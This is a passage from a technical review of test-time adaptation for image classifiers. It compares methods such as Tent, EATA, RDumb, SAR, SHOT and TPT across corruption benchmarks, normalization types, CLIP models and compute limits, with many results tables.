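Larger batches don't help if their images are alike. Sixty-four consecutive frames from a parked car contain little more information about the class mix than one frame. The SAR paper recommends layers that normalize each image separately. These avoid the problem of shared statistics, but the gradient steps can still make the model less accurate.

### Streams that never restart

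The continual protocol does not restore the source model when the corruption changes. Maharana and colleagues warn that, besides accumulating errors, the adapted model can lose what made the source model accurate.

Yu and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions in sequence without restarting the model between them. On ImageNet-C, Tent's accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.1%, SAR's from 45.9% to 40.5%, and EATA's only from 48.3% to 47.8%. But on CIFAR-10-C, Tent improved slightly, from 79.8% to 80.9%, and CoTTA from 80.7% to 83.5%, so what a model learns from one corruption can apparently help with the next.

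Test-time adaptation looks worse on much longer streams. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as in the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at one severity. Every image has two corruptions, and over the stream one fades out in small steps while the other grows stronger. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination of corruptions and severities, then chose paths along which its accuracy stays near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions.

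The table gives the ResNet-50's average accuracy with batches of 64 images. The first results column covers the 15 ordinary ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence.

| Method | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| BN adaptation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
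| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

BN adaptation, which carries nothing from one batch to the next, beats the source model at all three levels, while Tent and CoTTA end up far below it. ETA looks safe on the shorter stream but fails on CCC-Medium, so a benchmark of 750,000 images can be too short to reveal the failure. EATA's weight penalty, which ETA lacks, is enough to prevent the failure with this network.

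The figures for Tent on the shorter stream differ from the 37.1% that Yu and colleagues report for a similar sequence with the same type of network. The difference may come from the learning rate, the order of the corruptions or the number of images per corruption. Tent's long-run accuracy is evidently sensitive to such details.

RDumb runs ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Press and colleagues chose this interval on the four held-out corruptions, where intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps gave almost the same accuracy. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because ETA learns quickly. On the held-out corruptions, its accuracy peaks after about 200 steps and then falls more slowly than it rose, so it stays near the peak for most of each cycle.

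Across nine networks on CCC-Medium, RDumb beats EATA on seven by an average of 4.5 points and trails it on two by an average of 0.25. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), EATA scores 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb reaches 50.2%. RDumb's advantage is less consistent on CCC-Hard, where EATA is ahead on four of the nine networks, and on one of them both methods are below the source model. Periodic resetting is therefore a strong baseline but doesn't guarantee a gain.

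Resetting also repairs only the damage that accumulates. CCC draws its images at random from the ImageNet validation set, so the class mix stays roughly balanced. In a stream sorted by class, test-batch statistics would do harm from the first batch after a reset.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) raises two further objections to RDumb. Accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and the best reset interval probably differs between streams. The paper also reports the long-run decline on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, so it isn't limited to corruptions. The decline affects several newer methods whose slowly changing teacher should in theory have prevented it.

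### Single images from changing corruptions

Recent work has made progress on long streams of single images. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, propose SEGA, which resets the model when its predictions become fragile and not on a fixed schedule:

1. It erases random blocks covering about 10% and then 20% of the image, and measures how much the entropy of the prediction changes at each stage.
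2. It keeps a running average of this sensitivity and restores the source weights when the average exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.
3. It skips roughly the fifth of images with the lowest sensitivity, which have little to teach the model.
4. On the rest, it lowers entropy and trains the model to give consistent predictions for the intact and erased versions.

Doloriel and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence through a ViT-B/16. SEGA lowered the error from 55.8% without adaptation to 37.1%, compared with 40.8% for RDumb and 43.8% for Tent. The reset rule mattered most: without steps 2 and 3, the error was 62.2%, worse than with no adaptation, and restoring the reset rule alone brought it down to 37.7%. SEGA took about five times as long to run as the unadapted network.

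Mixing the corruptions image by image is a harder test. In Schneider and colleagues' control, it removed almost all of BN adaptation's gain. A transformer that handles one image at a time shares no statistics between images, but its gradient steps can still conflict. M2A, a 2026 method that trains on partly masked images, has an error of 42.4% on ImageNet-C when the corruptions come in sequence and 89.6% when they are interleaved, compared with 53.6% for the source model. SEGA's error rises only from 37.1% to 39.7%.

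These comparisons come from Doloriel and colleagues, who developed SEGA, and they vary the corruption but not the class mix. The team presents SEGA as a method for corruption streams, not as a general solution. It remains unknown how SEGA would perform on a stream sorted by class, or whether protecting it against such a stream would reduce its accuracy on shuffled images as much as that protection reduces NOTE's.

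## Does the gain depend on the network being adapted?

The size of the gain depends heavily on the network. Most of the corruption results so far come from ResNets with BN layers and plain training augmentation, such as random crops and flips. These networks have a weak point that adaptation can repair cheaply, because noise or haze makes their stored statistics wrong. Another network might gain less for any of three reasons:

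- It has no stored statistics to replace.
- It makes fewer errors to begin with.
- Its training data already included images like those in the test set.

A single comparison rarely separates these reasons, because two networks usually differ in several of these respects at once.

### Networks that compute statistics for each image

Group normalization divides a layer's channels into groups and computes one mean and variance per group, separately for each image. Like layer normalization, it works the same way in training and in use. Because the statistics come from the image itself, the layer largely cancels a uniform change such as haze without adaptation, whereas a network with batch normalization has to be adapted first.

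Zhao and colleagues ran their benchmark on networks with all three kinds of normalization. The table gives error rates at severity 5, with online adaptation and oracle selection.

| Network | Test set | Source | BN adaptation | Tent | SAR | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, batch norm | CIFAR-10-C | 44.3% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-26, group norm | CIFAR-10-C | 30.9% | – | 36.8% | 29.4% | 20.8% |
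| ViT-Small, layer norm | CIFAR-10-C | 14.2% | – | 8.1% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-50, batch norm | ImageNet-C | 82.4% | 72.3% | 61.9% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, group norm | ImageNet-C | 70.4% | – | 76.8% | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | ImageNet-C | 66.9% | – | 43.3% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Before any adaptation, the ResNet-26 with group normalization has an error rate on CIFAR-10-C 13.4 points lower than the one with batch normalization (BN). For comparison, the BN network gains 16.8 points from new normalization statistics. On ImageNet-C, the gap between group normalization and BN is 12.0 points, more than the 10.1 points gained from BN adaptation. The training recipes may also differ, so the normalization layers may not explain all of either gap.

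On CIFAR-10-C, SHOT brings both kinds of ResNet to almost the same final error, 21.0% and 20.8%, but the gain is 23.3 points for the network with BN and only 10.1 for the one without. On ImageNet-C, the gains are 20.0 and 7.3 points. More than half of SHOT's gain on these BN networks therefore comes from their higher error before adaptation. The rest doesn't depend on BN, and SHOT still removes nearly half of the errors on ViT-Small.

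### Entropy minimization without the repair

Tent raises the error of the group-normalized ResNet-26 from 30.9% to 36.8%, even with oracle selection. It lowers the error on nine corruptions, makes no difference on JPEG compression and raises the error on the other five (the three kinds of noise, frosted glass and pixelation). The source model misclassifies more than 40% of the images on each of those five, and at most 31% on each of the other ten. In a BN network, new statistics improve the predictions before Tent starts to reinforce them. In a group-normalized network, Tent has to start from the original predictions, and it seems to make them worse where they are poor.

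Niu and colleagues designed SAR in 2023 to prevent such failures. They recommend group or layer normalization over BN, but found that Tent can still collapse on networks with these layers, and they traced the collapse to certain test images that produce very large gradients. SAR's entropy filter skips many of these images. For the rest, SAR moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises entropy most, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This steers the parameters toward values where entropy stays low even if a noisy step shifts them slightly.

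In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, SAR lowers the error of the group-normalized ResNet-50 from 70.4% to 58.0%, while Tent raises it to 76.8%. The difference is largest on fog, where the source model's error is 66.1%, SAR's is 41.7% and Tent's is 83.4%. SAR's safeguards reduce the risk of collapse but don't remove it, since SAR still raises the error on elastic transformation from 83.9% to 94.0%. On the smaller ResNet-26, SAR lowers the average error by only 1.5 points.

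Vision transformers respond much better. Yu and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and with ViT-B/16, and obtained these accuracies:

| Method | ResNet-50, batch norm | ViT-B/16, layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2% | 31.6% |
| Tent | 43.8% (+25.6) | 51.1% (+19.5) |
| CoTTA | 38.9% (+20.8) | 44.4% (+12.8) |
| SAR | 45.9% (+27.7) | 63.3% (+31.7) |
| SHOT | 45.1% (+26.9) | 64.4% (+32.8) |
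| EATA | 48.3% (+30.2) | 64.8% (+33.2) |
| NRC | 32.1% (+14.0) | 13.6% (−18.0) |

The transformer has no stored statistics and starts with fewer errors, yet SAR, SHOT and EATA gain more on it than on the ResNet-50. So neither the missing statistics nor the better start is enough to make gains small. Tent's smaller gain comes partly from snow and frost. It adds only 2.9 points on snow and loses 6.6 on frost, and after ten passes its accuracy on both is below 1%. EATA reaches 67.7% on snow and 66.2% on frost.

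Tent's weakness on snow may be due to its settings. The ViT-Base used by Zhao and colleagues also starts with 15.8% accuracy on snow, and Tent raises it to 47.6% with oracle selection.

Different trained networks also share the name "ViT-B/16". On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent adds 19.5 points to a ViT-B/16's source accuracy of 31.6% in this benchmark, 12.0 points to 44.2% in the tests of Doloriel and colleagues, and 7.7 points to 55.5% in those of Fan and colleagues. The protocols differ, and Fan and colleagues mix all the corruptions in one stream, which makes adaptation harder. Still, the gain shrinks as source accuracy rises, as one would expect if better training leaves less for adaptation to correct.

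### Training that does part of the work in advance

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They trained ResNet-26 models on CIFAR-10 under five augmentation policies, saved checkpoints along the way and adapted each checkpoint to CIFAR-10-C. The policies were:

- no augmentation
- standard augmentation, meaning random crops and flips
- MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, combined with the standard crops and flips
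- AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of an image
- PixMix, which mixes training images with complex patterned pictures such as fractals

For checkpoints trained with standard augmentation, accuracy on corrupted images before adaptation strongly predicts accuracy after it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptation works better on better models. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since a method that added ten points to every checkpoint would produce a perfect correlation. SHOT's results are better evidence. SHOT can lower the accuracy of weak checkpoints while raising that of stronger ones, because a model needs reasonably good predictions before it can learn from them.

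AugMix and PixMix make the source model much more accurate on corrupted images, but adaptation then adds only a little. Fully trained models with these augmentations still have the highest accuracy after adaptation. In a hypothetical case, adaptation might raise a plainly trained model from 55% to 78%, a gain of 23 points, and an AugMix model from 75% to 82%, a gain of only 7. Heavy augmentation and adaptation evidently correct many of the same errors, so their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

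Good augmentation practice reduces the gain from TTA but not the final accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues' phrase "adverse effects" is misleading for anyone who cares about final accuracy. The smaller gain still matters a great deal for comparing methods, because a benchmark that uses plainly trained networks will show larger gains than users of well-trained networks can expect. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a WideResNet and with CCT, a compact vision transformer, so it isn't limited to one architecture.

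### CLIP and prompt tuning

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on a large collection of images with captions. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector x with a vector tₖ for each class k, computed from a sentence such as "a photo of a strawberry". The probability of class k is proportional to exp(tₖ · x / τ), where τ is a fixed number that controls how confident the predictions are. CLIP needs no labeled ImageNet photographs for this, so ImageNet is not its training distribution in the way it is for a ResNet-50.

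Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adapts the text side and leaves the image encoder unchanged. For each test image, it does the following:

1. It makes 63 versions of the image with AugMix, plus one lightly altered version.
2. It keeps the versions whose predictions have the lowest entropy and averages their probabilities.
3. It adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt so that this average has lower entropy.
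4. It classifies the lightly altered version with the new prompt, then restores the old prompt.

*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares TPT with its own method, ADAPT, using CLIP's ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracies, with gains over unadapted CLIP in brackets.

| Test set | CLIP | TPT | ADAPT, online |
|---|---|---|---|
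| ImageNet | 66.74% | 68.98% (+2.24) | 70.91% (+4.17) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.89% | 63.45% (+2.56) | 64.64% (+3.75) |
| ImageNet-R | 73.99% | 77.06% (+3.07) | 80.66% (+6.67) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.12% | 47.97% (+1.85) | 53.13% (+7.01) |
| ImageNet-A | 47.79% | 54.77% (+6.98) | 63.32% (+15.53) |
| ImageNet-C | 25.50% | 27.43% (+1.93) | 28.56% (+3.06) |

The usual order is reversed here. Both methods gain little on the corruptions and most on ImageNet-A, where a ResNet-50 gains practically nothing. TPT even lowers accuracy on all three kinds of noise, for example from 13.25% to 10.64% on Gaussian noise. A new prompt can't undo what noise does inside the image encoder, and every altered version of a noisy image is noisy too.

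TPT also gains 2.24 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its gains on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch are about the same size, so they look more like a general improvement in the classifier than a correction for the shift. Its gains are clearly larger only on ImageNet-R and especially ImageNet-A.

### More views of one image, or more images

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, help to explain the gain on ImageNet-A. They reran 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets, none of them a corruption benchmark, because earlier papers often copied each other's baseline figures despite using different prompts and model versions. All methods started from the same model and the same prompt, "a photo of a [class]", and the episodic methods received the same 64 versions of each image.

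One of the methods, DMN, stores the features of earlier test images and uses them to classify new ones. Sheng and colleagues ran it both with a single lightly altered version of each image and with AugMix versions. On ImageNet-A, with CLIP's ViT-B/16, the single version gives 48.1% accuracy, barely above CLIP's 47.8%, and the AugMix versions give 59.5%. ZERO, which changes no parameters and takes a vote among the versions with the most confident predictions, reaches 59.8%. Most of the benefit on these photographs therefore comes from using several versions of the same image rather than learning about the test distribution. A plausible reason is that some versions cut away a misleading background.

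Sharing information between test images helps more on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-A. ECALP, which spreads predicted labels between similar test images and doesn't use AugMix, gains 4.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch but loses 0.4 on ImageNet-A. ZERO shows the opposite pattern, gaining 2.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 12.0 on ImageNet-A. This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet-A's photographs share little that a model could learn.

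ADAPT also draws on other images. For each class, it stores up to 16 confidently classified test images and blends their average feature vector with the class's text vector. It then models the class as a normal distribution centred on the blended vector, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and combines the resulting scores with CLIP's own predictions. Without the selection of confident images, re-estimating the covariance lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 9.6%.

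Only part of ADAPT's gain comes from the test images, because it also uses class descriptions written by a GPT language model, while the CLIP baseline uses a single sentence. With that single sentence, ADAPT's average accuracy over ImageNet and its four natural variants falls from 66.5% to 64.7%, compared with 59.1% for CLIP. The descriptions therefore account for about a quarter of the gain on these datasets and about a third on ImageNet-C.

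Published figures for other methods can differ even more. Zhang and colleagues list 60.1% on ImageNet-A for TDA, a method that keeps a memory of earlier test images, but TDA reaches only 49.2% in the rerun by Sheng and colleagues. The CLIP baseline is 47.8% in both papers, so TDA gains 12.3 points in the first and 1.4 in the second. Differences in prompts and image versions may explain this gap. To avoid such differences, Sheng and colleagues held both constant where they could.

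Their main conclusion, that newer methods add little to TPT, holds for the averages on CLIP but not for every dataset. With SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, TPT gains 1.7 points on ImageNet-A and ZERO gains 16.8. On ten datasets with narrower subjects, such as car models and flower species, SigLIP averages 73.9%, and TPT is the only one of seven episodic methods to improve on that, by 0.2 points.

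### Adapting CLIP's image encoder

Other methods reach the image encoder by minimizing entropy with respect to the scales and shifts of its normalization layers, much as Tent does. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ramen*, analyze what this does in a network without BN statistics to repair. They consider one normalization layer with d features, two classes and a single gradient step with learning rate η. If the features are uncorrelated, the share of feature h in the total weight changes from 1/d to

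r_h = (1 + η · a_h) / (d + η · Σ a_l), with a_h = (t₁ₕ − t₀ₕ)² · Mₕ

The first factor of a_h is large when the two class texts differ on the feature. The second, Mₕ, is the average of p₀p₁vₕ² over the test images, where vₕ is the feature's normalized value and p₀ and p₁ are the class probabilities. Mₕ is large when the feature takes large values on images the model is uncertain about. The step raises the share of features whose a_h is above average and lowers the share of the others.

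If one feature represents shape and another color, with text differences of 2 and 1 and M = 0.02 for both, the products are 0.08 and 0.02. With η = 1, the share of shape rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If the stream mixes photographs with tinted pictures, raising M for color to 0.2, the share of shape instead falls to 0.47. The step then favours color because color varies between kinds of images, not because it helps separate the classes.

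Entropy minimization can therefore improve a network without BN, but it can go wrong on mixed streams. Ramen addresses this by adapting the model separately for each test image. It keeps earlier test images in a separate queue for each predicted class, retrieves those most similar to the current image from every queue, and combines their stored gradients into one update. After the prediction, it restores the original parameters. Bao and colleagues report strong results on both corruptions and style changes, which suggests that the small gains on ImageNet-C are due more to the limits of methods like TPT than to those of CLIP itself.

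### More accurate but overconfident

Methods that raise CLIP's accuracy often make its confidence less reliable. Sheng and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into 20 bins by confidence. A model that is 80% confident but right 65% of the time has an error of 15 points. On ImageNet and its four natural variants, TPT raises the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 44.2% to 47.2%, but also raises its calibration error from 6.1 to 16.4 points. The error is 53.0 points with ECALP and 12.0 with C-TPT, a version of TPT designed to limit the problem.

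Episodic adaptation also makes it slightly harder to tell when an image belongs to an unknown class. Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from each specialized dataset's list and measured how often the model gave higher confidence to an image of a listed class than to an image of a removed one. CLIP did so 66.2% of the time, and adaptation lowered this by 0.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

Robustness to deliberate attacks is an exception to this trade-off. On images altered to fool CLIP's ViT-B/16, average accuracy is 1.8% without adaptation and 1.9% with TPT, but 37.7% with ZERO's vote. Sheng and colleagues computed the attacks against unadapted CLIP, so an attacker who knew about the vote might lower accuracy further.

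### Shifts that pretraining already covers

CLIP's ResNet-50 classifies 58.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. But on renditions, CLIP's version scores 56.1% and the standard one 36.2%. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web. These presumably include many drawings, toys and tattoos, which ImageNet's annotators left out. The standard network reaches only 45.9% even after five passes of robust pseudo-labeling on the renditions, so wider pretraining achieves more on this shift than adaptation does.

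On renditions, broad pretraining seems to shrink the gain from adaptation mainly by leaving fewer errors to correct, not by making adaptation less effective. SigLIP starts at 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the best episodic method adds 2.2 points. This removes about a fifth of the remaining errors, whereas robust pseudo-labeling removes 15% for the standard ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues' EfficientNet-L2, also trained on far more images than a standard ResNet-50, similarly gained fewer points on renditions, but adaptation removed a larger share of its errors.

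Additional training on labeled images can also reduce the gain from test-time adaptation. CoOp learns CLIP's prompt from 16 labeled ImageNet photographs per class before testing. On the ten specialized datasets, TPT adds 2.0 points to the original CLIP ResNet-50 but only 0.9 to the CoOp version, which starts slightly higher. As with AugMix, the earlier training may already have made part of the correction that adaptation would make.

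But a network that makes many errors doesn't always gain more. TeCoA, which retrains CLIP's image encoder to resist adversarial attacks, averages only 36.2% accuracy on the same ten datasets. Five of the six episodic methods that Sheng and colleagues report for it lower that accuracy, while ECALP raises it by 5.0 points.

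## Which features of corruption benchmarks favour adaptation?

The size of a gain depends on the test set as well as the network. The usual corruption test applies one corruption at a time to a whole set of images, often only at the highest severity, and uses a network that makes many mistakes on them. It also assumes that every image belongs to a known class and sets no limit on computing time. These last two conditions raise gains on natural test sets too, so they explain little of the gap. The single corruption, high severity and high source error matter more, though high source error alone doesn't guarantee a large gain.

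### One corruption at a time

When every image has the same corruption, one correction can work for all of them. Schneider and colleagues showed, using a control with mixed corruptions, that nearly all of the gain from BN adaptation on ImageNet-C depends on the images having the same corruption.

Batch size matters much less, at least once a batch holds a few dozen images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, adapted a WideResNet to six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5. BN adaptation raised average accuracy from 68.5% to 82.3% with batches of 32, and to 83.6% with batches of 512.

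Methods that keep their updates from one batch to the next also benefit when the model is reset before each corruption. With resets, Tent reaches 42.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023). Without resets, it reaches only 9.6%, about half the source model's 18.2%, in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026). Both studies use a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller loss without resets, so the 33-point gap is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

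### Severity

Guha Majumdar and Saha's main experiment covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Each combination has 10,000 images and starts with a fresh copy of the source model. The table averages over the 15 corruptions.

| Severity | Source accuracy | BN adaptation | Tent | Share of errors Tent removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | +3.5 | +4.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 81.3% | +7.0 | +7.8 | 42% |
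| 3 | 74.9% | +11.6 | +12.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 67.6% | +15.7 | +17.2 | 53% |
| 5 | 56.5% | +23.1 | +24.9 | 57% |

Tent gains 13.3 points on average over the five severities, but a paper that tested only severity 5 would report a gain of about 25 points. The gain is larger at severity 5 partly because there are more errors to remove. If Tent removed 30% of the errors at every severity, it would gain about 13 points at severity 5. The other 12 points come from removing a larger share of the errors.

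On ImageNet-C, severity seems to matter less for BN adaptation. Schneider and colleagues measured an average gain of 11.5 points across severities, and gains at severity 5 were between 10 and 15 points in later tests.

This small preprint covers only one network and one dataset, and its results for EATA need particular caution. Guha Majumdar and Saha wrote their own version of EATA, whose results differed from those of BN adaptation by an average of only 0.09 points. They suggest that filtering can make EATA effectively inactive, and their settings probably explain why. Their version skips any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average of earlier predictions. A confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 with an even spread over ten classes, so the filter would reject nearly every image.

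### Errors available to remove

A model that makes few mistakes leaves adaptation little to gain and something to lose. Suppose the source model errs on a share E of the images. Adaptation corrects a share r of those errors and spoils a share d of the answers that were right. The gain is then

gain = E · r − (1 − E) · d

If adaptation corrects 40% of the source model's errors (r) and breaks 4% of its correct predictions (d), accuracy rises by 15.4 points when the source error is 44% and falls by 1.4 points when it is 6%. Accuracy does not change when the source error is about 9%.

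The CIFAR-10-C results fit this pattern. Tent lowers accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, and BN adaptation and the EATA version each lower it in seven. These are mild cases of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur, on which the source model is already at least 90% accurate. On the mildest brightness change, BN adaptation lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and Tent by 1.1. Under severe impulse noise, the source model is only 27.1% accurate, and Tent raises its accuracy to 67.0%.

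Guha Majumdar and Saha similarly argue that BN adaptation gains most on noise corruptions and least on weather corruptions because the source model copes fairly well with weather. The order is different on ImageNet-C. The next table compares their results with ImageNet-C figures from *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, an earlier version of Alfarra and colleagues' paper.

| Corruption group | BN gain, CIFAR-10-C, all severities | BN gain, ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Source error, ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
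|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +25.9 | +13.6 | 97.7% |
| Blur | +14.4 | +10.7 | 83.8% |
| Digital | +7.3 | +21.5 | 81.4% |
| Weather | +4.6 | +14.9 | 69.1% |

On ImageNet-C, errors are highest on noise, but adaptation helps most on digital corruptions. Severe noise may leave too little of the image for new statistics to recover. Schneider and colleagues averaged over all ImageNet-C severities and found a larger gain on noise than on weather, so the choice of severity can change the order of the gains as well as their size.

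Source error also does not explain the gap between corruptions and natural shifts. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 1, the source model has an error of 13.1%, and BN adaptation lowers it by 3.5 points. On the re-collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1, the source model in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has a similar error of 12.8%, but BN adaptation raises it by 6.2 points. The networks differ, but a difference of nearly ten points is hard to attribute to that alone.

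Alfarra and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they adapt the same ResNet-50 to three test sets. One of them is ImageNet-3DCC, a newer corruption benchmark that uses depth estimates to fit its effects to the three-dimensional scene. The percentages in brackets are shares of the source model's errors. BN adaptation here blends stored and test statistics.

| Test set | Source error | BN adaptation | Tent | EATA |
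|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 82.0% | +15.3 (19%) | +24.7 (30%) | +30.0 (37%) |
| ImageNet-3DCC, severity 5 | 73.9% | +3.4 (5%) | +9.4 (13%) | +13.0 (18%) |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | +3.8 (6%) | +5.7 (9%) | +8.1 (13%) |

The network makes many mistakes on renditions, but every method removes a much smaller share of them than on ImageNet-C. BN adaptation gains no more on ImageNet-3DCC than on renditions, although ImageNet-3DCC's corruptions are also synthetic, so the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C seem to suit BN adaptation unusually well. ImageNet-3DCC may be harder because depth-dependent effects, such as fog that thickens with distance, vary across the image, and a single mean and variance per channel can't correct them.

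### A known class list

Every image in a standard corruption benchmark belongs to a class the network was trained on. A camera in use also records things outside those classes. Images of these things affect the batch statistics, and a method like Tent trains the network to make confident predictions on them.

Li and Shelhamer measured the effect by filling half of each batch with images that had the same corruption but came from unknown classes. For CIFAR-10-C, these images came from either CIFAR-100, which shows similar kinds of objects, or photographs of house numbers. Tent's accuracy on the known classes was 87.9% with no unknown images, 87.2% with CIFAR-100 and 85.3% with house numbers, compared with 81.7% for the source model. The house numbers thus removed more than two-fifths of Tent's 6.2-point gain over the source model.

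On ImageNet-C, the accuracy of OSTTA, a method designed for unknown classes, fell from 40.6% to 38.3% when the unknown images showed other objects and to 35.2% when they showed only textures. Accuracy also fell as the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, from 40.1% to 35.0% for OSTTA and from 29.6% to 18.4% for SAR on a network with batch normalization.

Accuracy on known classes also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and Shelhamer measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a known image gets a higher confidence score than an unknown one, where 50% is chance. With house numbers as the unknown images, Tent raised accuracy on the known classes but lowered the AUROC from 77.9% to 70.0%, so low confidence became a less reliable way to flag unfamiliar images.

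Some methods avoid this loss on CIFAR-10-C. UniEnt lowers entropy on images it classifies as known and raises it on the others, and reaches an AUROC of 87.2%. Li and Shelhamer also tried giving each class its own independent probability, so that all of them can be low at once. This raised Tent's AUROC to 83.0% while barely reducing accuracy. On ImageNet-C with unknown objects, however, neither method raised a ResNet-50's AUROC clearly above chance, and the source model's AUROC was already below chance at 43.5%.

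The fixed class list seems to explain little of the gap between corruptions and renditions, because ImageNet-R has one too. With images from unknown classes added, Tent reached 41.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R and EATA reached 43.8%. Alfarra and colleagues report 41.9% and 44.3% without them. If the two studies are comparable, unknown classes lower these methods' accuracy on renditions by at most one percentage point.

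### Free computing time

Most benchmarks wait for a method to finish one batch before they present the next. A live video stream doesn't wait. Alfarra and colleagues therefore simulate a stream that delivers batches exactly as fast as the unadapted network can process them:

1. The method receives a batch, adapts and predicts.
2. If this takes k times as long as an ordinary prediction, the next k − 1 batches arrive while the method is busy.
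3. The most recently adapted copy of the network classifies those batches without learning from them.
4. The method then adapts to the next batch that arrives.

BN adaptation keeps up with the stream. Tent takes about three times as long as an ordinary prediction, so it learns from one batch in three. MEMO takes 54 times as long as an ordinary prediction, and DDA, which uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification, takes 810 times as long. The table shows gains over the source model with and without the time limit.

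| Method | ImageNet-C, no limit | ImageNet-C, constant speed | ImageNet-R, no limit | ImageNet-R, constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | +15.3 | +15.3 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| Tent | +24.7 | +20.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 |
| SHOT | +22.1 | +22.9 | −6.5 | +1.2 |
| SAR | +25.8 | +18.6 | +6.3 | +4.2 |
| CoTTA | +20.5 | +14.0 | +6.5 | +2.3 |
| EATA | +30.0 | +26.4 | +8.1 | +6.7 |

Under the time limit, EATA stays first on ImageNet-C, but SAR falls from second to fourth and SHOT rises from fourth to second. SHOT improves when it trains on fewer batches, most on renditions, where the time limit turns a loss into a small gain. MEMO's gain on ImageNet-C falls from 5.7 points to 0.1, and DDA's from 17.6 to nothing. Alfarra and colleagues write that BN adaptation beats SAR under the time limit, but their table shows SAR ahead by 3.3 points.

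The time limit removes about 17% of Tent's gain on both corruptions and renditions. It removes 28% of SAR's gain on corruptions and 33% on renditions. Testing without the limit therefore inflates gains on both kinds of shift by similar proportions.

This protocol is lenient in that it ignores the compute needed to run a second copy of the network while the first one adapts. The earlier version of the paper includes a test with only one copy, where missed images receive random guesses. In that test, Tent's error on ImageNet-C is 87.0%, worse than the source model's 82.0%, while BN adaptation's error stays at 66.7%.

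*Tempora* criticizes the free second copy and the rounding in the protocol. Because of the rounding, if batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds per batch misses as many batches as one that needs 200. *Tempora*'s simulation measures time directly and lets a method start on the latest batch as soon as it finishes the previous one. Batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, but Tent needs 97.1, mostly for the gradient step after the prediction, so it answers 41% of the batches. With missed images counted as errors, Tent's accuracy is 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the source model and 30.8% for BN adaptation.

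These penalties depend on the speed of the stream. When batches arrive at a quarter of that rate, the ranking of methods is almost the same as without a time limit. The usual benchmark's lack of a time limit is realistic for someone who sorts a photo archive overnight.

### Why researchers keep using corruptions

Researchers can vary the severity of a programmed corruption while keeping the objects, labels and class frequencies the same. This let Guha Majumdar and Saha trace how the gain from adaptation changed from severity 1 to severity 5. ImageNet-R consists of collected images, so researchers cannot adjust the strength of their drawing style in the same way. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) criticise reliance on synthetic shifts but call them a good starting point because they are precisely defined and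 easy to apply to any image.

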